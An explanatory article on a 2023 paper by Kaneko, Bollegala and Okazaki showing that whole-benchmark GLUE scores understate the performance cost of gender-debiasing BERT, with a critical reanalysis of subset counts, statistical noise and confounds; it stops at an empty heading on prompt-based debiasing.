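# Danushka Bollegala on the underestimated performance costs of debiasing language models

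## What is debiasing, and how was its cost measured before 2023?

Language models learn from large collections of human writing. Along with grammar and facts, they absorb social bias, a tendency to link a social group with a trait or role based on a stereotype. Debiasing means changing a model, its training data or its prompt to reduce this bias. This can also destroy something useful, so researchers usually test the model on ordinary language tasks before and after debiasing and treat any drop in the score as the cost.

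Danushka Bollegala is a professor of computer science at the University of Liverpool and also an Amazon Scholar. In *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) argue that the usual tests underestimate the performance cost of debiasing because too few test items contain the words that debiasing affects. Bollegala carried out the study at Liverpool and not for Amazon.

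### Stereotype and factual gender

The 2023 experiments use BERT, a masked language model that Jacob Devlin and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). During pre-training, the long first phase of learning from raw text, the training program hides some of the words, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. It makes predictions for about 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each batch. For every gap, the model outputs a probability for each word in its vocabulary, which makes some biases easy to observe. If a mask symbol replaces the first word of "She is a nurse", the remaining words don't specify the nurse's gender, but a biased model gives "she" a higher probability than "he".

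A debiasing method should even out those two probabilities, but it should preserve gender that is part of a noun's meaning. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, call this kind of gender "factual", as in woman/she. The gender in nurse/she or pilot/he is stereotypical and can differ between periods and cultures. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) gives a prompt for each case. After "The salesperson laughed because", a good model should find "he" and "she" about equally likely. After "The king laughed because", it should strongly favour "he".

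Language models need factual gender information for some tasks. Limisiewicz and colleagues mention a chatbot that has to keep using the pronouns a user has asked for, and the question of which woman first won a Nobel Prize. The need is greater in translation, because German has separate words for a female and a male doctor and the translator must pick one. Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023) warn in *DiFair* that a model may look unbiased only because its gender signals have become weak in general, which a test that checks only for even probabilities would count as a success.

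Bollegala and Masahiro Kaneko, the first author of the 2023 paper, had already used this distinction in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2019). The 2019 paper dealt with an older technology that represents each word's meaning as one fixed vector, a list of numbers. They sorted words into feminine, masculine, gender-neutral and stereotypical, and removed gender information only from the last two groups. "Doctor" and "homemaker" should lose their gender associations, but "beard" and "bikini" could keep theirs, which might help a recommendation system, for instance.

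### Three ways to debias BERT

Kaneko and colleagues test three methods and apply each during fine-tuning, the shorter second phase in which a pre-trained model learns a particular task from labelled examples.

In counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), researchers take a list of word pairs such as he/she and king/queen, find training sentences that contain one of these words, and add copies with the word swapped for its partner. For example, they add "He is a nurse" to data that contains "She is a nurse", so that "nurse" appears equally often with either pronoun. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, applied CDA to English Wikipedia, turning "the man who pioneered the church" into "the woman who pioneered the church". They also tried training on the swapped sentences alone, which shifted the model further but sometimes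 overshot, linking professions with the opposite gender.

The swap ignores context. As Kaneko and colleagues point out, it also turns "She gets pregnant" into "He gets pregnant", and a model that learns from such sentences loses factual information about gender along with the stereotype.

Dropout needs no word list. It is a standard precaution against overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. At each training step, the program sets a random fraction of the network's internal values to zero. BERT's default fraction is 10%, both for the attention weights (which control how much each word influences the others) and for the hidden activations (the intermediate results passed from layer to layer). Webster and colleagues raised these to 15% and 20% respectively and gave the large version of BERT another 100,000 steps of pre-training. They reasoned that attention reinforces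 associations between the words of a sentence, so interrupting it more often should weaken gendered associations. As the 2023 authors note, this may also weaken associations the model needs.

Webster and colleagues did find a loss of performance in coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Raising dropout cut the correlation between the model's pronoun choices and the real share of women in each occupation from 0.37 to 0.10, but it also lowered the model's score on ordinary coreference from 0.93 to 0.88. CDA had smaller effects, lowering the correlation to 0.25 and the score to 0.92. Accuracy at guessing professions from biographies stayed at 0.87 under both methods.

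Context debiasing comes from Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*. It changes the model's internal vectors directly. In BERT a word has a different vector in each sentence and at each layer of the network. Write $E_i(w,x;\theta_e)$ for the vector of word $w$ in sentence $x$ at layer $i$, where $\theta_e$ stands for the parameters that training will adjust, and $\Omega(w)$ for the set of sentences that contain $w$. For each gendered word $a$, such as "she" or "man", the method first takes the mean of that word's layer-$i$ vectors over all the sentences in $\Omega(a)$. Call this average $v_i(a)$. The method then compares these averages with the vectors of occupational words $t$, such as "nurse" or "professor":

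$$L_i = \sum_{t}\sum_{x\in\Omega(t)}\sum_{a}\left(v_i(a)^\top E_i(t,x;\theta_e)\right)^2$$

The expression in brackets is an inner product, which equals zero when two vectors are orthogonal, that is, at right angles. Making $L_i$ small therefore pushes each occupational word towards a position where it carries no component along any of the gendered directions. On its own this could wreck the model, since the quickest way to shrink an inner product may be to distort everything. A further term limits the damage:

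$$L_{reg} = \sum_{x\in A}\sum_{w\in x}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert E_i(w,x;\theta_e)-E_i(w,x;\theta_{pre})\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_{pre}$ are the original parameters, $N$ is the number of layers and $A$ is the set of sentences containing gendered words. Training penalises changes to the vectors of all words in those sentences, both gendered words such as "she" and "king" and the words around them. The penalty doesn't apply to the sentences about nurses and professors, whose vectors the method is designed to change. Training minimises the weighted sum $L = \alpha L_i + \beta L_{reg}$, for which Kaneko and Bollegala chose $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.8$.

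### GLUE as the usual check

Researchers mostly used GLUE to check whether a debiased model still worked. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled this benchmark from nine existing English datasets.

| Task | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | Accuracy |
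| MRPC | Judge whether two news sentences mean the same | Accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | Judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | Rate the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or neither | Accuracy |
| QNLI | Decide whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question | Accuracy |
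| RTE | Decide whether one sentence entails another | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Decide whether a sentence still follows once a noun replaces its pronoun | Accuracy |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and suits data in which one answer is much more common. The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing, while the other two correlations compare the model's similarity ratings with human ones. Papers usually multiply all of these scores by 100. A point on SST-2 is then 1% of the sentences, but a point on CoLA is not, because CoLA is scored with the Matthews correlation.

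The overall GLUE score is an unweighted average over tasks, so WNLI, with 146 test items, counts as much as QQP, with 391,000. Researchers run their own checks on a development set, whose answers are public. In WNLI, this set reuses some sentences from the training set with the opposite answer, so a model that memorises its training data gets them wrong.

### The reassuring result

Kaneko and Bollegala tested context debiasing on five of the smaller GLUE tasks in 2021. BERT's average fell from 75.8 to 74.9, while two compact models, DistilBERT and ELECTRA, gained slightly. RoBERTa's average fell much further, from 80.6 to 68.7, and ALBERT's from 79.2 to 67.5. They reported a trade-off between accuracy and lack of bias, though they suspected that RoBERTa and ALBERT simply perform badly after further training. A control run supports that suspicion. When they drew the gendered and occupational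 word lists at random from the combined pool and repeated the procedure, the two models' averages fell at least as far, to 66.5 and 66.7. Much of the loss thus seems to come from the retraining rather than the removal of gender information.

The broadest survey of the period, *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021), reached the more reassuring conclusion that debiasing did little harm to a model's ability to learn tasks like those in GLUE. It compared five techniques, including CDA and dropout but not context debiasing. For CDA and dropout, the researchers gave each model 2,000 further steps of pre-training on a tenth of English Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned the models on each GLUE task as usual and averaged three runs. BERT scored 77.74 before debiasing, 77.52 after CDA and 76.28 after dropout. The score of GPT-2, which predicts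 each word from the words before it, rose from 73.01 to 74.21 with CDA and to 73.16 with dropout.

They conjectured that fine-tuning lets a model relearn whatever the task requires, even if debiasing removed it. They did not test this, but Webster and colleagues had earlier run a relevant experiment. They froze more and more of BERT's layers before fine-tuning on STS-B, which leaves the model less room to relearn. With most layers frozen, the dropout model's accuracy fell, so dropout had apparently removed useful features that full fine-tuning could restore. The CDA model stayed about as accurate as the original however many layers were frozen. Fine-tuning also brought back some of the gendered correlations, although less strongly than in a model without debiasing.

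The scores on individual tasks make the averages look less reliable. BERT's small loss with CDA comes entirely from WNLI, where accuracy dropped from 43.66 to 38.03, a difference of four items in a development set of 71. Without WNLI, the average would have risen by almost half a point. With dropout, nearly all of BERT's loss comes from WNLI and CoLA, and its CoLA score fell from 55.89 to 49.83. GPT-2's gain comes mostly from CoLA, where its score rose by more than eight points. ALBERT is a clear exception to the reassuring pattern, because with dropout its CoLA score fell from 55.51 to 12.37 and its average fell by 5.66 points.

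Meade and colleagues also measured language modelling, the prediction of words in running text, and found that debiasing often made it worse. The usual measure is perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 30.2 to 35.3 with CDA and to 37.4 with dropout, and another technique more than doubled it. BERT's perplexity improved slightly under CDA and dropout, perhaps because of the extra training on Wikipedia, the source of the test text. The harm fits the conjecture about GLUE, because this test involves no fine-tuning in which the model could relearn what it lost.

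Poorer language modelling also makes bias harder to measure. One common bias test, StereoSet, counts how often a model prefers a stereotyped completion to one that reverses the stereotype. The ideal is 50%, which a model would also reach by picking at random. After CDA, ALBERT's figure improved from 59.93% to 55.85%, but the rate at which it preferred meaningful completions to nonsensical ones fell from 89.77% to 77.11%. BERT's StereoSet figure hardly moved under CDA or dropout, and on a test of associations in its sentence vectors both versions came out more biased than the original. Debiasing may therefore not have worked on BERT, which makes a small loss of performance less reassuring.

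All of this evidence on GLUE comes from scores averaged over whole datasets. Wang and colleagues chose the datasets for variety in genre, size and difficulty, and had no reason to check how often they mention a nurse, a mother or a king. A debiased model could score several points lower on sentences about such people, and the average would barely change if those sentences were rare.

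## How did the 2023 paper measure the cost, and what did it find?

Kaneko and colleagues looked for such a hidden loss by scoring the sentences about women, men and occupations separately. Their short conference paper, published in November 2023, reports two experiments. The first compares the three debiasing methods on all nine GLUE tasks. In the second, they apply one of the methods more and more heavily and track the scores.

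### Picking out the test items

The experiments use bert-base-cased, a version of BERT that distinguishes capital from small letters. For each GLUE task, the researchers fine-tune the model once without debiasing and once with each debiasing method. They always use the task's full training data, without separating the sentences about women or men. The debiasing settings follow the papers that introduced the methods, and the other settings are a widely used software library's defaults.

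They then search each development set for words from three lists: female words like "she", male words like "he", and occupations like "nurse" or "professor". Kaneko and Bollegala had used the same lists for context debiasing in 2021, taking the gendered words from another research group and the occupations from their own 2019 paper. Since CDA and context debiasing both rely on these lists, the search finds the instances whose words those methods act on most directly.

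One such instance, an MRPC example in Hugging Face's reference page for the dataset, *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)*, pairs two news sentences about a man named Amrozi who accused his brother of distorting evidence. The words "his" and "brother" would put it in the male subset. An instance can belong to several subsets, as a sentence about a nurse and her husband would.

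For each subset $S$, the researchers calculate the performance difference

$$d_S = \text{score}_S(\text{debiased}) - \text{score}_S(\text{original})$$

and compare it with the same difference on all instances. If $d_S$ is lower, the overall score understates the cost of debiasing for that kind of text. The models are the same in both cases, and only the choice of test items changes.

The table gives the number of instances in each development set, with percentages added.

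| Task | All | Female words | Male words | Occupational words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 1,043 | 174 (17%) | 722 (69%) | 96 (9%) |
| MNLI | 9,832 | 3,467 (35%) | 8,875 (90%) | 1,415 (14%) |
| MRPC | 408 | 101 (25%) | 391 (96%) | 96 (24%) |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 2,149 (39%) | 5,371 (98%) | 1,066 (20%) |
| QQP | 40,430 | 7,415 (18%) | 29,638 (73%) | 3,331 (8%) |
| RTE | 277 | 113 (41%) | 269 (97%) | 94 (34%) |
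| SST-2 | 872 | 187 (21%) | 691 (79%) | 75 (9%) |
| STS-B | 1,500 | 513 (34%) | 1,277 (85%) | 151 (10%) |
| WNLI | 71 | 27 (38%) | 71 (100%) | 6 (8%) |

MNLI has two development sets, and the count of 9,832 matches the size of the harder one, whose sentences come from different kinds of text than the training data.

Kaneko and colleagues conclude that GLUE contains little data about women and occupations. This is fair for occupational words, which appear in less than a quarter of instances in every task except RTE. Female words are more common and appear in about 40% of instances in RTE and QNLI. The paper's conclusion also describes gender-related instances in general as a small fraction of the benchmark, which contradicts its own count of male words. That count is surprisingly high, which raises doubts about how the search matched words.

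### How an average hides a loss

When the score is accuracy, the overall performance difference is a weighted mean of the difference on the subset and the difference on the remaining instances. If the subset makes up a fraction $p$ of the dataset, then

$$d_{\text{all}} = p\,d_S + (1-p)\,d_{\text{rest}}$$

MNLI is scored by accuracy, so the formula applies exactly, apart from rounding. With CDA, the model loses 0.55 points overall and 0.90 points on the 3,467 instances with female words. Here $p$ is about 0.353, and solving for the last term gives

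$$d_{\text{rest}} = \frac{-0.55 - 0.353\times(-0.90)}{0.647} \approx -0.36$$

The debiased model gets about 54 more instances wrong than the original. About 31 of these are among the 3,467 instances with female words, and the other 23 are among the remaining 6,365. The error rate therefore rises two and a half times as much on instances with female words as on the rest, but the published GLUE score would show only the overall drop of 0.55 points.

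Rearranging the formula shows when the overall score misleads most:

$$d_S - d_{\text{all}} = (1-p)(d_S - d_{\text{rest}})$$

The rarer the affected sentences, the less a drop in performance on them changes the overall score. A subset that covers nearly the whole dataset can't differ much from the average unless the few remaining instances behave very differently, which limits what the male subset can show in most of these tasks.

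A gain on some instances can also hide a loss on others. With context debiasing, accuracy on QNLI rises by 0.25 points overall but falls by 0.19 on instances with female words, so by the same arithmetic it must rise by about 0.54 on the rest. A researcher who saw only the overall score would conclude that debiasing had slightly improved the model.

The calculation doesn't work for CoLA or STS-B because their scores are correlations, and the correlation for a whole dataset isn't the weighted mean of the correlations for its parts. Comparing a subset with the whole still makes sense for these tasks, but we can't use it to work out how the model did on the remaining instances.

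### The results for the three methods

These are some of the most telling of the 27 combinations of task and method, with performance differences in points.

| Task and method | All | Female words | Male words | Occupational words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, CDA | −1.36 | −3.42 | −2.01 | −1.45 |
| STS-B, CDA | −1.01 | −1.95 | −1.34 | −1.10 |
| SST-2, CDA | −0.11 | −0.81 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| RTE, CDA | −1.16 | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.13 |
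| CoLA, dropout | +0.42 | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.07 |
| QQP, dropout | +0.53 | +0.13 | +0.47 | +0.30 |
| QNLI, context | +0.25 | −0.19 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| QQP, context | +0.14 | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| SST-2, context | +0.22 | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.12 |

The largest gap is on CoLA, the grammar task, where CDA lowers the score by 1.36 points overall and by 3.42 points on sentences with female words. On SST-2, which uses film reviews, CDA lowers the score by only 0.11 points overall and by 0.81 points on sentences with female words. SST-2 has 187 such sentences, so the 0.81-point loss amounts to fewer than two answers.

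In eight of the 27 combinations, debiasing appears to improve the model overall. Four of these show a loss on the instances with female words (CoLA with dropout, and QNLI, QQP and SST-2 with context debiasing). The other four, all with dropout, show a smaller gain on those instances, so the overall score exaggerates the benefit but doesn't hide a measured cost. On QQP, for example, the gain is 0.53 points overall and 0.13 on the instances with female words.

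Kaneko and colleagues write that the effects of debiasing are "consistently underestimated across all tasks". The subset with female words does worse than the whole dataset in all 27 combinations. Across all three subsets, the subset does worse in 74 of 81 comparisons. Three others are ties, all on WNLI, where the male subset contains every instance and so must match the whole dataset. The remaining four are exceptions from RTE and WNLI, the two smallest datasets. CDA harms the subset less than the whole dataset in three of them, and dropout does in the fourth.

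The gaps are more consistent in direction than in size. Only seven of the 81 exceed half a point, and five of those are on CoLA. For most tasks, the overall score understates the cost by a few tenths of a point.

### Why the pattern differs by method

Averaging the published differences over the nine tasks makes the three methods easier to compare.

| Method | All | Female words | Male words | Occupational words |
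|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | −1.03 | −1.64 | −1.23 | −1.09 |
| Dropout | −0.33 | −0.59 | −0.52 | −0.59 |
| Context debiasing | −0.30 | −0.63 | −0.52 | −0.52 |

CDA lowers performance about three times as much as the other two methods overall. The researchers attribute this to its word swaps, which ignore context, as in the example of the pregnant "he".

Kaneko and colleagues explain the differences between the subsets by the words each method uses. CDA swaps gendered words and leaves occupational words alone, so the loss on occupational instances should be close to the overall loss. On average it is only 0.06 points larger, compared with 0.61 for female words. Context debiasing changes the vectors of occupational words directly, and the average loss on occupational instances is 0.22 points larger than the overall loss, the same gap as for male words. They describe the occupational loss under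 context debiasing as among the largest, but it is the largest of the three subsets only on RTE, while the loss for female words is the largest on six of the nine tasks.

Dropout uses no word list, and its losses are spread fairly evenly over the three subsets, which partly fits the explanation. However, dropout still does worse on these subsets than on the full datasets, while a method that targets no particular words might be expected to harm all sentences equally. Dropout may weaken learned associations that the model relies on more in sentences about people. The sentences in the subsets may also be longer or harder for reasons unrelated to gender. The experiment includes no comparison with equally difficult sentences that lack the listed words, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

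The paper also doesn't explain why female words fare so much worse than male words under CDA. Part of the reason is probably that the male subset covers most of each dataset, so its results stay close to the average. But subset size can't explain why occupational words, which are rarer than female words in every task, show a much smaller gap. The explanation the paper does give accounts for that contrast better.

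### Raising the degree of debiasing

If debiasing causes the losses, more debiasing should cause larger ones. The second experiment tests this on the three largest datasets, QQP, MNLI and QNLI, using CDA.

The technique comes from an earlier study of how to judge tests of bias, *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2023). They trained 11 versions of a model on different mixtures of sentences with male words and sentences with female words, raising the share of male sentences, $r$, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then had BERT fill the gap in sentences such as "[blank] is a writer", using occupations without a strong stereotype. The original BERT gave "he" an average probability of 0.48 and "she" 0.28. After training on an equal mixture, the two probabilities were almost the same, and the probability of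 "he" rose with higher values of $r$, so changing the mixture could control the model's gender bias.

In the debiasing paper, $r$ instead means the debias rate, the fraction of training instances in which the researchers swap gendered words. They again raise $r$ in steps of 0.1, from 0 (no swaps) to 1 (every instance swapped), and compare each resulting model with the original.

The description does not specify whether the swapped sentences replace the originals or are added to them, which affects what $r$ measures. If they replaced the originals, the data would be most balanced at $r = 0.5$, and at $r = 1$ the original imbalance would return with the genders reversed. If the researchers added the swapped sentences, as in ordinary CDA, balance would keep improving up to $r = 1$. Adding them fits the researchers' statement that a larger $r$ makes the data more balanced.

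On all three datasets, the losses on the female, male and occupational subsets grow as $r$ increases. The overall performance difference on QQP and MNLI rises and falls with no such trend. On QNLI, the overall score fluctuates only a little and tends to get worse as $r$ increases, much like the score on the male subset. Kaneko and colleagues suggest that this is because QNLI contains more gender-related instances than the other two datasets, which makes its average more sensitive to debiasing. The similarity to the male subset is to be expected, since that subset makes up 98% of QNLI. Three datasets are too few to establish a general link between gender-related instances and sensitivity to debiasing, particularly since MNLI has almost twice QQP's share of female words but its overall score behaves in much the same way.

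An appendix checks that a higher $r$ reduces bias. It uses a test from *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2019), in which a model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). "The driver owns a cabinet" neither implies nor contradicts "The man owns a cabinet" or "The woman owns a cabinet", so the right answer for both pairs is "neutral". But one of the models that Dev and colleagues tested classified the first pair as an implication and the second as a contradiction.

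They filled templates with 164 occupations, three pairs of gendered words and a range of everyday activities, which gave more than two million sentence pairs. The measure, called fraction neutral, is the share of pairs for which "neutral" is the model's most probable answer:

$$FN = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[n_i = \max\{e_i, n_i, c_i\}\right]$$

$M$ is the number of pairs, and $e_i$, $n_i$ and $c_i$ are the probabilities of entailment, neutrality and contradiction for pair $i$. The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An unbiased model would score 1, and BERT scored 0.397 in the 2019 study.

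Kaneko and colleagues applied this measure to their models trained on MNLI and found that bias fell as $r$ rose. Their performance on the gender-word subsets also fell, which is the paper's most direct evidence that the loss accompanies debiasing. However, a model that answers "neutral" more often also gets a better score on this measure, whether or not it treats men and women more alike.

Even a steady relationship between $r$ and the losses wouldn't show that removing bias harms the model, because a higher $r$ also puts more unnatural or false sentences into the training data, and these could lower performance by themselves. The experiment can't separate these two causes because it uses only CDA, which changes text more crudely than the other methods.

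### What the authors recommend

Kaneko and colleagues recommend that researchers evaluating debiasing score the instances with gender-related words separately, rather than rely on the whole benchmark. This requires no new test data or further training. Anyone who has already evaluated a debiased model on GLUE could sort the existing answers by word list and recalculate the scores. According to the paper, the procedure would work for any pre-trained model.

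Their own evidence covers one model, bert-base-cased, and one language, English. They didn't test the debias-rate method in languages like Spanish or Russian, which have more grammatical markings of gender than English, so swapping a noun may also require changing the words around it. They studied only gender bias, as a contrast between female and male. They say further work should check whether the same trend appears for non-binary genders and other social biases.

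They also caution that the study measures how debiasing affects performance and can't establish how much bias each method removes, and they refer readers to dedicated tests such as StereoSet for that. The paper reports bias scores only in its appendix on CDA and MNLI. Dropout and context debiasing reduced performance less than CDA did, but they may also have removed less bias.

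## How far do the numbers support the claim?

### How rare are the affected sentences?

Kaneko and colleagues argue that the affected sentences are rare, but they report male words in 98% of QNLI instances and all 71 WNLI instances. These counts look implausibly high, because nearly every QNLI question or the Wikipedia sentence paired with it would have to mention a man.

The search may have matched strings of letters instead of whole words. The male list includes "he", which also occurs inside "the", "she", "they" and "when". The authors don't specify how they matched words.

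The WNLI training set, which shares some sentences with the development set, allows a partial check. Hugging Face displays its first 100 instances, and by a hand count about half of them contain no male pronoun or noun. One begins "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large" and involves no people. But all 100 contain either a male word or the letters "he" inside another word. A search for whole words would therefore select about half of these instances, while a search for letters would select all of them, as in the published count for the development set.

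Female words give a similar result, since "her" occurs inside "there" and "she" inside "shelf". Female pronouns and nouns appear as whole words in 19 of the 100 instances. Searching for the strings "she" and "her", even inside other words, raises the count to 31, which is closer to the published 38% for the development set. This suggests that the published count included matches inside words, but the development set may differ from these 100 instances. The search code or a list of the selected instances would settle the question.

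If the search did work this way, the male subset consists largely of sentences that contain "the", and its results are weak evidence about sentences that mention men. The main claim would be less affected. Sentences about women would be even rarer than in the published counts, which would support the scarcity argument, and the female subset would include irrelevant sentences that make any loss on the relevant ones look smaller.

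### Differences smaller than one answer

Kaneko and colleagues don't report how many times they trained each model, how much the scores varied between runs, or any significance test. This matters most for the smallest subsets. Only six WNLI instances contain an occupational word, so if the score is accuracy, one answer changes it by 16.7 points. A single pair of models then couldn't produce the reported difference of −2.71 under CDA, and an average would need about 40 runs. On the 75 SST-2 instances with occupational words, one answer changes accuracy by 1.33 points, but none of the three reported differences exceeds 0.25. The figures may be averages over many runs, or they may use another score. The paper mentions neither, so readers can't tell how precise the figures are.

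Two of the three authors had earlier been more cautious about WNLI. In 2021, Kaneko and Bollegala dismissed two improvements on it, one of them 11 points, as insignificant because its test set is so small.

Repeated runs matter because fine-tuning depends partly on chance. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the training examples. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT many times with different seeds and found sizeable differences in performance, especially on small datasets. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced much of this instability to vanishing gradients, where the signals that adjust the network shrink almost to zero. They also found that models with the same error on the training data could score noticeably differently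 on test data.

CoLA, which has the largest gap in the 2023 paper, is one of the smaller datasets. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) used 20 seeds each on CoLA, MRPC and RTE because small datasets tend to give less stable results. The CoLA subset with female words has 174 sentences, and one changed answer moves the Matthews correlation by more than a point, so the 3.42-point loss under CDA amounts to only two or three changed answers.

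### How much could chance explain?

To estimate how much of a difference could be due to chance, we need to know how often two runs disagree. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) measured this for RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, using five seeds. On average, two runs gave the same answer for 98.1% of SST-2 instances, 96.84% of QNLI instances and 96% of QQP instances.

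Suppose that a share $d$ of the answers changes between two models and that each change is as likely to help as to hurt. Each instance then adds +1, −1 or 0 to the difference in correct answers, with a variance of $d$. For a subset of $n$ instances, the difference in accuracy has a standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance, of roughly

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

For the SST-2 instances with occupational words, this gives $\sqrt{0.019/75} \approx 0.016$, or 1.6 points. For the QQP instances with female words, it gives $\sqrt{0.04/7415} \approx 0.0023$, or 0.23 points. The performance differences in the table come from the 2023 paper, but the standard errors are estimates calculated this way.

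| Subset | Instances | Estimated standard error | CDA | Dropout | Context debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, occupational words | 75 | 1.6 | −0.25 | +0.23 | −0.12 |
| SST-2, female words | 187 | 1.0 | −0.81 | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| QNLI, female words | 2,149 | 0.38 | −1.42 | −1.11 | −0.19 |
| QQP, female words | 7,415 | 0.23 | −0.69 | +0.13 | −0.12 |

The formula agrees with what Zhou and colleagues observed. It predicts a standard error of 0.10 points for the whole QQP development set. They measured a standard deviation of 0.07 between seeds, which implies the same 0.10 for the difference between two runs. However, BERT may be less stable than RoBERTa-large, and debiasing may change more answers than a new seed does. Either would make the true errors larger, while averaging over several runs would make them smaller.

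On SST-2, every difference in the table is smaller than its standard error. The CDA losses on QNLI and QQP are at least three times their standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them. But the paper's claim is about the gap between a subset and the whole dataset, which is smaller than the loss. On QQP with CDA, the gap is 0.48 points with an estimated standard error of 0.21, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 50. On QNLI with CDA, the gap is 0.29 points with a standard error of 0.30, well within the range of chance.

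The best evidence for the claim is that the subset with female words does worse than the whole dataset in all 27 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because the three methods share an original model on each task. But even if we count each task only once, the female subset would do worse on all nine by chance only about once in 500 tries. The debias-rate experiment also supports the claim, because the losses on the subsets grow with $r$ and it uses the three largest datasets, where chance matters least. The general pattern is therefore more credible than most of the individual figures.

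Two of the figures for context debiasing are hard to reconcile. Accuracy on QNLI rises by 0.25 points over all 5,463 instances (about 14 more correct answers) but falls by 0.06 points on the 5,371 with male words (about three fewer). For both figures to be right, the debiased model would have to answer about 17 more of the other 92 instances correctly, a gain of about 18 points on those instances.

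For this to happen, the original model must have got at least 17 of those 92 instances wrong, and debiasing must have corrected nearly a fifth of the group without introducing offsetting errors. The estimated standard error for 92 instances is only about two points. Nothing about context debiasing suggests that it would improve results this much on sentences without male words. A misprint, or scores from different sets of runs, would be a simpler explanation. The case matters to the paper's argument because it is one of the four in which an overall gain hides a loss on female words.

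### Other possible causes of the gap

Even a gap that isn't due to chance may have nothing to do with the removal of gender information. Longer sentences are more likely to contain a listed word and may also be harder to classify. If debiasing makes a model slightly worse on difficult sentences in general, the losses will be larger on the selected sentences whatever they are about. Kaneko and colleagues could have tested this by comparing each subset with sentences of similar length on which the original model made about as many errors.

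In 2021, Kaneko and Bollegala used random word lists as a control. These left BERT's GLUE average almost unchanged, at 75.9, while the real lists lowered it to 74.9, which suggests that the choice of words matters for BERT. But most of the one-point difference comes from small datasets, including RTE, where the gap of 3.2 points is about nine answers. The 2023 paper has no such control, so it's unclear whether random words would produce the same gaps between subsets.

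Dropout can serve as a rough control because it doesn't target any words. Averaged over the nine tasks, the female subset does worse than the whole dataset by about 0.25 points with dropout, 0.33 with context debiasing and 0.6 with CDA. For male words the gap is about 0.2 points under all three methods. So much of the pattern may appear whenever something disturbs the training, and only CDA's effect on female words clearly stands out. But dropout also weakens gendered associations, which could account for some of its losses on these sentences.

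CDA has its own problem because its word swaps can produce false sentences, such as "He gets pregnant", and ungrammatical ones. "Her" can correspond to either "his" or "him", so a fixed list of pairs will often give the wrong one. One public list on Hugging Face pairs "his" with "hers", which would turn "his book" into "hers book", and pairs "beard" with "toque", a kind of hat. It is not clear whether the 2023 study used this list or one with similar faults.

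Such errors would be especially harmful on CoLA, where the model is trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. If a swap makes a correct sentence ungrammatical but keeps its label, the model is trained to treat the mistake as correct. This could explain why CDA's largest loss occurs on CoLA. To separate the effect of faulty sentences from that of debiasing, researchers could keep only the swapped sentences that remain grammatical and plausible, then check whether the losses persist.

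### When a stereotype gives the right answer

Kaneko and colleagues worry that debiasing removes useful information. A lower score doesn't always mean it has, since a model can reach the right answer through a stereotype. Suppose the task is to decide whether the nurse needed advice in "The nurse called the engineer because she needed advice". A model that links nurses with "she" will answer correctly without working out why someone might make the call. If the pronoun were "he", the same shortcut would lead the model to pick the engineer, which would be wrong.

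Debiasing may stop the model from using stereotypes as a shortcut without teaching it to reason about the sentence. The model would then do worse on sentences that match the stereotype and better on sentences that go against it. If a benchmark contains more of the matching sentences, the model's overall score would fall, even though it has lost only an unreliable way of guessing.

Shortcuts are a familiar worry with tasks like MNLI and RTE. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, proposed testing a model that sees only the second sentence of each pair. Such a model can't compare the two sentences, so if it does better than guessing, the wording of the second sentence must reveal some of the answers.

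A similar test could separate lost knowledge from lost stereotypes. Researchers could take the items that only the original model got right, swap the genders wherever that leaves the correct answer unchanged, and retest the original model. If it now fails, it was probably relying on a stereotype, but if it still succeeds, debiasing has probably damaged something useful. The 2023 paper gives only total scores, so readers can't tell how many lost answers were of each kind. The claim that debiasing destroys useful information depends on this distinction, but the paper's claim that averages understate the drop in scores does not.

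## Do later models and better-targeted tests show the same cost?

The 2023 experiments covered one model, BERT, and three methods that act during fine-tuning. Many newer models follow written instructions, so the easiest way to debias them is to ask them to avoid stereotypes. Bollegala has since co-written two papers that are relevant to whether this prompt-based debiasing reduces performance less.

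### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

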